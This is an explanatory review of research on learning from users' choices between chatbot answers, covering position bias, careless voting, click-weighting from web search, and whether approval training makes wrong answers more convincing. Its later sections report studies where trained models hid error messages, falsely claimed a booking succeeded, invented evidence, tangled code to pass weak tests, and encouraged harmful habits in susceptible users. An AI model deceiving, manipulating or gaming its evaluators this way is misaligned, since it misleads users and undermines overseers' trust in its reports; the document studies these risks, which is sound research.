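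People who see only one answer accept many errors. *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* quotes an account of experiments in which 1,372 participants accepted faulty AI reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time. A user who also sees a second answer that disagrees can at least tell that one of the two must be wrong, though not which one.

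Most real requests have no answer key. Miroyan and colleagues had three experts judge 100 of the Search Arena comparisons. Excluding ties, the experts agreed with the user 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random votes. Not all the disagreements are mistakes by users, since only the person who wrote a request knows exactly what it was for.

### Telling taste from error

These features may win because they make answers better. Someone who has just lost a parent may need comfort more than correction, a detailed answer is often more useful, and a list can make instructions easier to follow. Some of the evidence supports this. Users valued length less for simple lookups, and people in two of the three Meta datasets had little or no preference for validation when a moral claim was invalid. Hosking and colleagues found factual errors in 18.6% of the answers written in complex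 language and 25.0% of those in simple language. With about 60 answers in each group, the difference could be chance, but a rater who takes complex language as a sign of knowledge isn't necessarily wrong.

The reply doesn't cover cases where an independent check showed that the feature was misleading. Irrelevant citations don't make an answer more reliable, and an authoritative tone doesn't make up for a factual error. Whether a preference for confident answers does harm depends on how well the people who have it detect mistakes.

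Suppose users pick the more confident of two correct answers 60% of the time, and pick a correct answer over a wrong one 95% of the time when both sound equally confident. The Bradley-Terry formula then predicts that a confident wrong answer will beat a less confident correct one 7% of the time. If the preference for confidence stays the same but the 95% falls to 62%, the confident wrong answer will win 48% of the time.

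Studies of naturally occurring pairs, such as Search Arena or the analysis of 23 features, can't distinguish these situations because they show which features correlate with winning, not what would happen if only one feature changed. Splitting the pairs by whether the user was right, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues did, is more informative, provided the grading model recognizes invalid claims. Hidden instructions about tone come closer to a true experiment, but they also change the answer's content.

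A cleaner experiment would use a correct and a wrong answer to each question, each written in a plain and a confident version with the same facts. Choices between the two correct answers would show whether users prefer confident wording, and choices between the plain correct answer and the confident wrong one would show how often that preference leads them to pick the wrong answer. The same design would work for length, layout and citations.

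Personal advice would need a different test because nobody can write down the correct answers in advance. Researchers could ask people which of two replies they prefer, then ask again weeks later, when they know what they did, such as apologizing or breaking up, and whether they regret it. Cheng and colleagues measured people's intentions right after the conversation, and Hall and Hart measured how much people felt they had learned, so it remains unknown how often users would later change their choice.

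## Do users choose differently from paid raters?

Users and expert raters mostly agree about which of two answers is better, at least when the users visit a website to compare answers. Picks in a live product are probably less reliable, because people are busy with something else, may read only one of the answers and often don't respond.

### What each group knows

Users know what their request was for. Someone who asks for a note to a landlord knows how firm it should be and will have to deal with the landlord's reaction. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, make a similar point about web search. An expert assessor has to guess what everyone who typed the same words wanted, while a person who clicks on a result acts on their own need.

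Such guesses can be inaccurate. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), annotators tried to identify the emotions that writers had reported in their own posts. Their agreement with the writers ranged from 0 to 0.45, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

There are also many users, and together they know about far more subjects than any hired team. But nobody checks their choices, as Cai and Li (2025) point out about ChatGPT's two-answer screen in *Users as Annotators*. A company can test paid raters with questions whose answers it already knows, or repeat a question to see whether a rater is consistent. It can't easily do this with users, who write their own requests and have no duty to judge carefully.

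Paid raters have instructions and time, and some have expertise, which matters when flaws are hard to see. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) tested AI advice for people whose abusers use technology against them. Experts judged 22 answers perfect, but the other participants' ratings did not differ clearly between those answers and the flawed ones. With so few perfect answers, the test could have missed a small difference.

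Experts sometimes agree with general users. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), both therapists and general users rated AI answers higher than answers written by therapists. Even with detailed instructions, raters may not judge each quality separately. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026), Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues had outsiders rate transcripts on qualities such as satisfaction, trust and rapport, and many of these ratings reflected one overall impression.

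### How often they agree

Researchers at three public comparison sites asked experts to judge answers that users had already voted on. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) covers ordinary chat, and *VisionArena* (2024) covers questions about images, with PhD students as the experts. For *BigCodeArena* (2025), two experienced programmers reviewed 470 conversations, ran all the code and had up to ten minutes for each decision.

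| Answers compared | Experts agreed with users | Experts agreed with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Chat, GPT-4 Turbo against Llama 2 | 73% and 78% | 90% |
| Chat, GPT-4 Turbo against GPT-3.5 Turbo | 74% and 83% | 79% |
| Questions about images, without ties | 72% | 77% |
| Code | 80% and 86% | 83% |

Where there are two figures, each is for a different expert. For code and for the second chat comparison, one expert agreed with the users more often than with the other expert. Users did worst in the first comparison. *Chatbot Arena* attributes most of the gap between users and experts to users making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. Even a small gap matters if most of the users' mistakes favor the same kind of answer, because repeated training can amplify a slight preference.

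People sometimes change their minds when they judge the same two answers again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. This is the rate we would expect if people had a settled preference about each pair and each judgment matched it 80% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). The answers differed in how they used what the model remembered about a person, which may be unusually hard to judge. Still, some of the disagreement between users and experts probably comes from both groups judging inconsistently.

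Experts can also be wrong about what a user needed. Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, checked how often a majority of outside annotators agreed with the programmer who had made the original choice. The majority agreed with the programmer on 25 of 30 short code completions, 20 of 30 edits and 21 of 30 chat answers. With only 30 examples of each task, these differences could be due to chance. Where the two disagreed, the programmer may have considered things that outsiders couldn't see, such as their team's conventions. AI models were a poor substitute for either group, since even the best of 13 AI judges predicted programmers' choices only 6 to 18 percentage points better than chance.

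The experts in these studies were not typical paid raters. The closest evidence about ordinary raters comes from Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who compared datasets and found that Chatbot Arena voters favored undeserved validation on moral and personal matters much more than Anthropic's paid raters did. But the two groups judged different answers to different requests, which may explain the difference.

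Visitors to a comparison site have also chosen to compare answers. ChatGPT's two-answer screen interrupts people who wanted to do something else.

### Position, reading and speed

The clearest measurement of choices made during real work comes from programming. In *Copilot Arena*, Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a code editor extension that shows two suggestions, one above the other. Programmers press Tab to accept the top one, press Shift+Tab to accept the bottom one, or keep typing to ignore both. The extension put the suggestions in random order, so neither position had better code on average, but programmers chose the top one 86% of the time.

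Programmers could choose the top suggestion with Tab, the easier keystroke, but they took a median of 6 seconds to do so, and 9 seconds to choose the bottom one. Chi and colleagues conclude that choosing the top one was not automatic. However, 6 seconds is also long enough to read the top suggestion, find it good enough and never look at the other. The timing gives some support to this explanation, because programmers who chose the bottom suggestion took longer when the two were similar, as people do when they compare closely, while those who chose the top one did not.

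A programmer can sensibly accept a suggestion that is good enough, but the data then record a win over another suggestion that the programmer may not have read.

Random order stops this habit from favoring either model, but it doesn't recover the lost information. Suppose one suggestion would win 60% of the time if position made no difference. With Copilot Arena's position advantage, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that it would win 90% of the time on top and 20% of the time below, or 55% overall. A company would need about four times as many picks to detect a 55% win rate as to detect a 60% one. If the company always put its new version on top, that version could win 80% of the time even if its suggestions were worse.

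Position seems to matter much less when people's only task is to judge answers. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of AI answers in many languages, showed annotators a tenth of the answer pairs a second time with the order reversed, and they gave the same verdict more than 90% of the time on average. In the data behind *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), people chose the second of two answers almost exactly half the time.

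The 86% therefore may not hold for ChatGPT, which shows its replies side by side. But that layout can also make replies hard to compare. In the OpenAI forum thread *A/B Testing UX Is Actively Discouraging Feedback and Producing Garbage Data*, a user complained that an iPad cut off the edges of both replies, so reading them meant repeatedly scrolling sideways. When short of time, this user skipped the question or picked at random. This is a single complaint, so it isn't evidence of how common the problem is.

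Programmers using Copilot Arena were less likely to accept either of the two suggestions the longer they had to wait for them. Copilot Arena showed the suggestions only when both were ready, so that a fast model couldn't gain an advantage by finishing first. In a product that displays each answer as the model writes it, some users might choose the first complete answer without waiting for the other.

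### Forced choices and careless clicks

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how Chatbot Arena lets people vote for either answer, call a tie or say both are bad. ChatGPT users are asked only which response they prefer. When *PARIKSHA*'s annotators found made-up content in both answers, they still picked a winner 53% of the time. In the other 47% of cases, a screen without a tie button would have pushed them to record a preference they didn't have.

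A user in the *Stupid Feature* thread described reloading the page to avoid choosing between two conflicting answers, and once running into the message limit as a result. Other people may click on anything to make the question go away. Cai and Li describe this with a simple formula:

P(pick A) = 1/2 + η × (p − 1/2)

Here p is the share of attentive people who would prefer answer A, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for someone who clicks at random to 1 for someone who chooses carefully. If p is 60% and η is 0.5, the user chooses A only 55% of the time.

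Random clicks weaken the measured preference without reversing it, so a company can partly make up for them by collecting more choices. Careless clicks do more harm if they follow a pattern. Someone who always clicks on the left adds to the position effect, and someone who glances at both answers and picks the tidier one rewards formatting over content.

Cai and Li propose a way to find careless users. A company shows each user pairs of answers, one from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. Attentive users should pick the stronger model more often, while careless users should pick each about equally often. The company then trains only on picks from users who seem attentive.

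Suppose attentive users pick the stronger model 70% of the time. An attentive user is then about five times as likely as someone clicking at random to pick it exactly 14 times out of 20, but only about twice as likely to pick it exactly 5 times out of 7. Copilot Arena collected an average of seven votes per user, which would rarely be enough to tell the two groups apart.

The method also depends on knowing how often attentive people prefer the stronger model. If a user picks it 60% of the time, the user may be fully attentive and the model only slightly better, or the model may be better every time and the user clicking mostly at random. Cai and Li suggest having engineers or language experts judge a few dozen examples, so their method uses hired judges to calibrate users. With 50 examples, though, the estimate would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

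A bigger risk is that unusual taste can look like carelessness. Someone who carefully chooses the weaker model's shorter answers will have the same record as someone who clicks at random, so the filter will remove both. Cai and Li suggest grouping similar users or taking their requests into account, which would help if the company can identify the right groups.

### Who responds

Copilot Arena served more than 4.5 million suggestions in three months and collected 11,604 votes from 1,642 users, or about one vote for every 390 suggestions. Little of what people see may therefore end up in the data. This ratio doesn't measure people's willingness to give feedback, because many of the ignored suggestions probably appeared while someone was just typing.

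A small sample is a problem only if the people in it differ from everyone else. Suppose 70% of users prefer short answers and respond to 2% of comparisons, while the other 30% prefer long answers and respond to 8%. Then 63% of the picks will favor long answers, even though most users prefer short ones. Collecting more picks the same way will only make the company more certain of the wrong result.

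If the company knew who belonged to the first group, it could correct this by giving each of that group's picks four times as much weight. But weighting can't recover the preferences of a group that never responds. Paid raters aren't a cross-section of users either, since they applied for the work and were hired.

Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, studied how much feedback to collect from each person when the total is limited and an AI model guesses everyone's remaining preferences. They proved that collecting the feedback that most improves average accuracy can leave one group badly represented, even when the same amount of feedback could have met every group's minimum needs. They trained models only on synthetic preferences, so their results don't show how unrepresentative people's real choices are.

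*Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025) found that users scored a model leniently and that their scores only weakly matched the opinions they expressed in interviews. Choosing between two answers avoids this leniency, because a user who would give both four stars still has to pick one.

Hostile users can also distort feedback deliberately.

### How web search dealt with the same problem

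Search companies had to interpret people's choices long before chatbot developers did. *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2005) tracked students' eyes while they used Google to answer ten questions. The students looked at the first and second results about equally often but clicked on the first much more. When they clicked on the first result, they had looked at the second only 57% of the time.

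The first result might simply have been better, so the researchers secretly swapped the top two results for some students. When judges considered the new top result more relevant, students clicked only that result 15 times and only the second one once. When judges considered the second result more relevant, students still clicked only the top result 10 times and only the second one 7 times. Relevance affected the students' clicks, but so did their trust in Google's ranking. Only five students with usable eye-tracking data saw swapped results, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

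The researchers reversed the order of the whole page of results for other students, who clicked on less relevant results on average because the good ones were further down. A click therefore shows only that a result looked better than the others the person noticed.

Joachims and colleagues proposed treating clicks as comparisons. If someone skips the second search result and clicks on the third, the click should count as evidence that the person preferred the third to the second. In the first part of the study, preferences inferred this way matched the judges' preferences 81% of the time, while two judges agreed with each other 90% of the time.

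According to the 2016 paper, this rule has a flaw. People can only skip results above the one they click, so every inferred preference contradicts the existing order. A system that learns from these preferences tends to reverse its own ranking.

The 2016 paper instead gives each click the weight

1 / (chance that the user looked at that result)

Suppose everyone looks at the first result, a quarter of people look at the fifth, and 40% of people want each result. In 1,000 searches, the first gets 400 clicks and the fifth gets 100. Counting each click on the fifth result four times makes the two totals equal.

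To estimate how likely people are to look at each position, the search engine randomly moves results from lower positions to the top in a small experiment. If results get four times as many clicks at the top as in fifth place, people look at fifth place about a quarter as often as the top. Joachims and colleagues proved that the weighted clicks give a correct estimate on average if every relevant result has some chance of being seen and the estimated chances are right. The method also improved the results of a working search engine.

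The simplest version assumes that people judge a result the same way wherever it appears. The students' trust in the first result violates this assumption, so a search engine would need a more detailed model of clicking to correct for trust as well.

### Applying this to chatbots

The same correction is harder to make for chatbots. A click on a search result shows that the person saw it, which is all the weighting needs. A choice between two replies is a real comparison only if the user read both, and the click doesn't show whether they did.

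A company would therefore need evidence of what the user read before each pick, such as how long each reply was on the screen and how far the user scrolled. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) describes an experiment that records people's eye and mouse movements while they compare chatbot replies side by side. The researchers ask for bullet points in randomly chosen replies to see whether the layout changes where people look. Experiments like this could show how well mouse movements, which are easy to record, indicate what people have read.

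The company could then discard picks from people who probably read only one reply, and give the remaining picks more weight where people rarely read both. If users read both replies in 75% of short pairs and 25% of long ones, each fully read long pair should count three times as much as a fully read short one. This assumes that people who finish long replies have the same preferences as those who don't. If almost nobody finishes very long replies, the few remaining picks would get very large weights and the results would be unreliable.

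Position bias is easier to correct. The company can put each reply on a random side, record the placement and estimate each side's average advantage across many different requests, without showing the same private conversation to several people. Letting users pick a tie or skip the question would also reduce meaningless picks. But these corrections wouldn't help with errors that users miss even after reading both replies carefully.

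### Whether a second answer makes people more careful

Showing two answers may also help people notice errors when the answers contradict each other. One online experiment tested this by having 252 people read one, two or three AI-written passages about which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Some passages correctly named the United Kingdom and others named Germany. Participants then answered questions about the passages and could not look anything up.

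Contradictions between passages lowered people's opinion of the AI and slightly improved their answers. The improvement was clear with two passages but not with three, which may have been too much to read. Contradictions also made people less willing to give up their own view. Among participants whose initial answer differed from the AI's, 54 of 57 switched when all the passages they saw agreed. When two of three passages agreed, 38 of 54 switched to the majority's answer.

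This is an advantage of the two-answer screen over a single reply, but users can still choose badly. Some participants settled the contradiction by trusting the passage that seemed more fluent or matched what they already believed. They also did worse on the main question when the first passage they saw was wrong. The experiment used a single factual question and didn't ask anyone to choose a preferred answer, so it shows how contradictions affect readers but not whether they improve the data that companies collect.

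Later work found that consistency can be misleading. In interviews for *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants said contradictions were one of the things that affected how much they relied on ChatGPT. Some became more confident after it gave the same answer several times. But two replies from the same model can easily share a mistake, so a user who sees both may trust the wrong answer more than if they had seen only one.

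## Does training on approval make wrong answers more convincing?

Training on approval can make wrong answers more convincing, especially when the model has little chance of finding the right answer and the judge has little chance of checking the model's answer. The best-known experiment found a large effect on human judges, but later researchers found serious flaws in its training setup. Theory and a newer experiment support the basic idea but don't show how strong the effect is in commercial models.

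### The 2024 experiment

People overlook mistakes in answers that already exist, particularly confident ones. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on approval produces more mistakes of the kind people overlook. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the form of preference training that uses a reward model.)

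In one task, a model read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the passage, but passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which take roughly 15 minutes to read.

In the other task, a model wrote a program to solve a difficult coding problem. Ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes to decide whether the program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. In both tasks, judges earned more money for correct decisions.

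The researchers trained two models on the passages. One used a reward model trained on people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other used a reward model trained on users' votes on Chatbot Arena. For programming, the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after training | Wrong answers that judges accepted, before and after |
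|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Passages, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Training barely changed the models' true accuracy, but afterward judges accepted about 24 percentage points more of the wrong answers about passages and 18 points more of the wrong programs. These figures cover only the questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

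The judges probably also rejected more of the correct answers about passages. About half of the answers were wrong, so accepting 24 percentage points more of the wrong ones should have raised approval by about 12 points, but it rose by only 6 and 9.4 points with the two reward models. With the first reward model, the judges ended up wrong 58.5% of the time on questions with two options, which is worse than guessing.

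Reduced effort by the judges doesn't explain the result, since they used their full three minutes on the passages both before and after training and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. A few gullible judges don't explain it either, since error rates rose for at least 71% of the judges in every setting. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the remaining wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the imperfect reward was responsible, rather than training in general.

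### What the convincing mistakes looked like

Before training, a model arguing for a wrong answer often contradicted itself. In one case it began by defending answer A and ended by defending B. After training, its arguments were more consistent and their logical errors were harder to spot.

Both versions invented evidence, but the trained model's made-up evidence was more relevant. It supported a wrong answer about open-access publishing with invented economic statistics, and a judge wrote that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct." It also quoted real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, so even judges who checked the quotations could be misled.

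The untrained model's wrong programs typically failed the first test a judge wrote, while the trained model's could pass all three to five tests the judge wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, but its error was easier to find.

The trained model also wrote more tangled code, with fewer separate functions. Judges who couldn't follow the code had to rely on simple tests, and the training had rewarded the model for passing those. Obvious errors, such as reading past the end of a list, became rarer, so judges who looked for those first found less to object to.

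Nobody had asked the models to mislead anyone. Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on their own model.

### Flaws in the experiment

In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, who had hoped to build on this work, published a review of its code, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the software had cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens before giving it to the model in training. According to GPT-4o, 86% to 88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question.

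The reward model scored each argument without access to the passage, so the score could not depend on whether the answer was right. The model being trained could raise its score only by arguing better. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model learned to give the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then gave both models the full passages, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had it reason before answering. They used a general reward model, as in the Chatbot Arena setting. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. When they withheld the full passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell while its reward rose. The missing information therefore explains much of the failure to improve, but the choice of model or the instructions also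 mattered.

Wen and colleagues replied that they limited information by design, because real judges often can't check long sources. That is a reasonable defense of limiting what the reward model sees, since it stands in for a hurried person. It doesn't justify showing the model answering the question only a tenth of the passage. A company training a model to answer questions about documents would normally let it read them. The original paper didn't mention either restriction.

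The review by Chandna and colleagues also has gaps. They retrained a model in only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human judging. In the programming task, the software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which might have encouraged dense code, but they didn't test this by retraining.

A model's mistakes can also become more convincing as its accuracy rises. Suppose accuracy rises from 49% to 72%, while the share of wrong answers that judges accept rises from 47% to 70%, as it did in the Chatbot Arena setting. Out of 100 answers, judges would then accept about 20 wrong ones instead of 24. People would be misled less often, but the remaining mistakes would be harder to notice. Nobody has measured whether this happens with the corrected setup.

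Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), including Fluri, argue more broadly in *Position* that many studies that describe AI failures in human terms need stronger evidence before anyone bases critical safety decisions on them.

### When the judge sees only part of what happened

Even careful judges can reward the wrong behavior if they can't see everything that matters. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what training does in that case. They assume that judges form a belief about what happened from what they can see, and choose whichever outcome seems better on average.

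One of their examples is a program that installs software for a user. It first installs the drivers for a graphics card, which always works, and can then try to install CUDA, which lets other programs use the card for calculations. The user sees only a log of messages, and the program can keep error messages out of it by adding a short instruction to the command.

Suppose the user thinks, when the log doesn't mention CUDA, that there is a 20% chance a failure was hidden and an 80% chance the program never tried. The 20% is invented, but the true values below come from one version of the researchers' example.

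| What happened | True value | What the log shows | Value to the user, judging by the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA works | 11 | both successes | 11 |
| CUDA not attempted | 1 | drivers only | −0.2 |
| CUDA failed, error visible | −4 | drivers and an error | −4 |
| CUDA failed, error hidden | −5 | drivers only | −0.2 |

The value of −0.2 is the weighted average of what the user thinks might have happened (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × −5). By the Bradley-Terry formula, a user comparing the two failures will prefer the hidden one 98% of the time, even though it is worse.

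If the installation works half the time, showing errors is worth 3.5 on average and hiding them is worth 3.0, but hiding them looks worth 5.4 to the user. A company that trains the program on the user's comparisons will get one that hides errors, even if it collects more comparisons.

More suspicious users would make hiding less attractive. Training favors hiding errors as long as the user's suspicion is below

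5 / (5 + r)

where r is how much worse a hidden failure is than a visible one. Here r is 1, so users would need to be more than 83% sure that a silent log conceals a failure. If r were 5, a suspicion above 50% would be enough.

Too much suspicion causes a different problem. Suppose the installation has only a 10% chance of working, so it would be best to stop after the drivers. A user who is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure will value stopping at −4.4. An open attempt is worth −2.5 on average, so training favors the attempt even though it will probably fail.

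Lang and colleagues use the term overjustification for giving up real value to avoid being underestimated. They compare it to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. In another example, a program prints a long log that the user doesn't want, just to show that an installation succeeded. A chatbot could do something similar by padding an answer with every step it took.

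The researchers proved that when the best-looking behavior and the truly best behavior are different, training on such comparisons always leads to overjustification, to behavior that looks better partly because people overestimate it more, or to both. The proof, which also covers DPO, assumes that the same events always produce the same visible record. It doesn't show how often the best-looking and truly best behavior differ in practice.

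If a company knew exactly what users believed when they saw each log, it could sometimes correct for this. In simulations, training with that knowledge produced the best behavior in three of four cases where ordinary training had failed. But the correction can't always work, because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the program was set to hide errors. In that case, the company can't learn from comparisons of logs which setting the user would prefer.

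### When a model stops reporting what it knows

In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), Liang, Hu and colleagues studied a simulated shop where the assistant could know more than the customer. Customers saw the prices of three products and wanted one with a particular feature. The researchers controlled what the assistant knew about the cheapest product, which would please the customer most if it had the feature. They compared an 8-billion-parameter Llama model before and after training for immediate satisfaction.

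| What the assistant knew about the product | Said it had the feature, before training | Said it had the feature, after training |
|---|---|---|
| it has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| no information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| it lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

When the assistant had no information, it admitted this 62.3% of the time before training and 9.7% afterward. Meanwhile, the share of its replies that got the top satisfaction rating rose to over 80%.

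To find out whether the model had become confused or had merely stopped reporting what it knew, the researchers asked it separate multiple-choice questions about the products. They treated the probability it gave to "true" as its belief and compared that with what it told customers. Their measure, the Bullshit Index, is

1 − |correlation between belief and claim|

The name comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used "bullshit" for speech that disregards whether it is true. Suppose a model is 90% sure that five products have a feature and 10% sure that five others do. If it claims that only the first five have the feature, the correlation between its beliefs and its claims is 1 and the index is 0. If it also makes the claim about four of the other five, the correlation falls to 0.33 and the index rises to 0.67. The index measures indifference to the truth rather than lying. A model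 that always said the opposite of what it believed would also score 0, because its claims would still depend on its beliefs.

Training raised the index by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model still represented the truth reasonably well, but its statements to customers depended on it less.

The paper also looked at what people bought. Before training, statements that were literally true but misleading were associated with purchases that scored 0.49 lower on the paper's scale of purchase quality. After training, the difference was 0.89. This result bears more directly on whether deception became more effective, although conversations with such statements may also have differed in other ways.

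The shop is an extreme case. Customers couldn't check the features, and the training rewarded their immediate satisfaction, so a false promise had no bad consequences until later. In a wider set of 2,400 advice scenarios, the same training increased four kinds of misleading language by only 8% to 10%, compared with 27% to 58% in the shop. An AI model labeled the misleading language, and people who labeled a sample often disagreed with one another about what counted as misleading.

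### Picking the most persuasive message

Choosing the most persuasive of several messages might also mislead a judge, even without training. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a small test of this. Two AI models that disagreed about a graduate-level science question discussed it for up to five rounds, and either could change its answer. A weaker AI model then gave the final answer.

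With a single message per turn, the judge was right on 67.5% of 126 questions. When GPT-4o used the most persuasive of several candidate messages, the judge was right 71.4% of the time with two candidates and 70.6% with four. When Claude did the same, the judge was right 69.1% of the time with two and 66.7% with four. The largest difference from the single-message result is five questions, which could easily be chance, so the test shows no clear benefit or harm.

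It is also a poor test of whether persuasive messages fool judges. The two models nearly always agreed in the end, and the judge accepted their shared answer in 363 of 365 cases across the three question sets. A persuasive message therefore mostly had to convince the other model.

Jiang and colleagues also tested something closer to a user's choice between two replies. When the judges saw separate answers from two models, only one of the answers being right, they gave the correct answer 57.0% of the time on average. Always trusting the more accurate model would have been right 64.6% of the time. When the models instead had to defend opposing answers in a debate, the judges were right only 49.2% of the time. The judges were all AI models, but the result shows that a second answer may do little to help someone who doesn't understand the subject.

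### Applying this to users' picks

Users choosing between two ChatGPT replies often have less time than the judges in the 2024 experiment. They aren't paid to be right, and they usually have no answer key. They may not see the web pages or computer output behind a reply, as in the situation Lang and colleagues describe. One of the 2024 reward models was also trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, which are much like these users' choices.

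But the 2024 judges decided whether a single answer was correct, while users compare two, so a contradiction between the answers can warn them that one is wrong. Users can also sometimes test an answer by following a recipe or running code, but they usually learn the result after choosing. If a user picked the wrong answer, the data will still favor it unless the company asks again later or the user returns to complain.

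The model's accuracy also affects how much users' picks reward convincing mistakes. Suppose a model answers one kind of question correctly 20% of the time, and its two replies are right or wrong independently. Both replies are wrong in 64% of pairs, so the user can choose only between two mistakes. Exactly one is right in 32% of pairs, and only those picks can directly favor the correct answer. If the model is right 90% of the time, both replies are wrong in 1% of pairs and exactly one is right in 18%.

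This fits what happened when Chandna and colleagues restored the missing passages. Once the model could find the right answer, training it for higher reward also made it more accurate. Better models should therefore have less to gain from convincing mistakes on questions they can answer. The risk remains for questions that are too hard for the model and whose answers users can't check, such as those about an unusual medical problem or the distant future.

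Commercial training also differs from these experiments in ways that could reduce the effect. The models in the 2024 experiment had 7 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models. Their training used a single source of reward, whereas OpenAI combines several. Thorough automatic checks of math and code also penalize convincing mistakes, but the two easy tests in the 2024 experiment were not enough.

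## Does choosing by audience reaction produce persuasion and manipulation?

Choosing by audience reaction can produce both, though the evidence is stronger for persuasion than for manipulation. In simulations, models trained on audience reactions learned to lie to users, encourage harmful habits and invent facts. In experiments with real people, replies chosen for persuasiveness changed political opinions somewhat more and were slightly less accurate. None of these studies trained a model on real users' choices in a live product.

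### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) uses "persuasion" for any influence that aims to change what someone believes or does. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts and sound reasons, and succeeds only if these hold up when the person examines them. Manipulation bypasses or weakens the person's reasoning, for example by exploiting a bias. Deception is manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief.

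A chatbot uses rational persuasion when it recommends a laptop because the battery lasts longest, manipulation when it exploits the buyer's fear of looking poor, and deception when it makes up the battery life.

It is awkward to say that a trained model deceives "deliberately", since it may make false statements only because similar ones earned approval. It seems reasonable to call a statement deceptive if training favored it because people believed something false. Ordinary errors don't meet that standard, so a count of false claims measures inaccuracy and is only weak evidence of deception.

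Manipulation doesn't always work. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran studies with 10,101 people in three countries and found that how often the model used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how far people changed their beliefs or behavior. Choosing by audience reaction should therefore favor manipulation only where it works on that audience.

### Singling out susceptible users

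In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, played by other language models. In each round, the researchers collected conversations, then trained the Llama model to write more replies like those in the best-rated conversations and fewer like those in the worst-rated. The selection pressure is similar to that from users choosing between two replies, though the simulated users didn't make such comparisons.

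In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and got an error message that the user couldn't see. Users tended to rate it poorly when it admitted the error. After training, the chatbot often said that the booking had succeeded, which is deception. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip instead, for example by mentioning the weather in New York. That is manipulation even if the weather is bad, because the chatbot brings it up to hide the failed booking.

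In another setting, when users asked whether they should try something harmful, such as smoking, the chatbot learned to leave out the risks. The simulation assumed that users who went ahead would enjoy it and rate the rest of the conversation more highly, so the chatbot could raise its ratings by changing what people did. The researchers acknowledge that this setup is unrealistic. When users asked political questions, the chatbot learned to agree with even their most extreme views. This is closer to sycophancy, because the users already held those views.

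The original model had gone through safety training and behaved well in almost all of these situations, but the harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. It also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

At first, every simulated user rewarded bad behavior by the chatbot. Williams and colleagues then made the test more realistic in a therapy-like setting, where users discussed problems such as smoking, gambling or violence. Most users now rated responsible advice highly, while a minority rewarded the chatbot for encouraging the problem behavior. Each conversation began with a short profile of the user, and the minority's profiles suggested that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot.

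Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when the profiles didn't describe the minority as gullible, as long as something else distinguished them.

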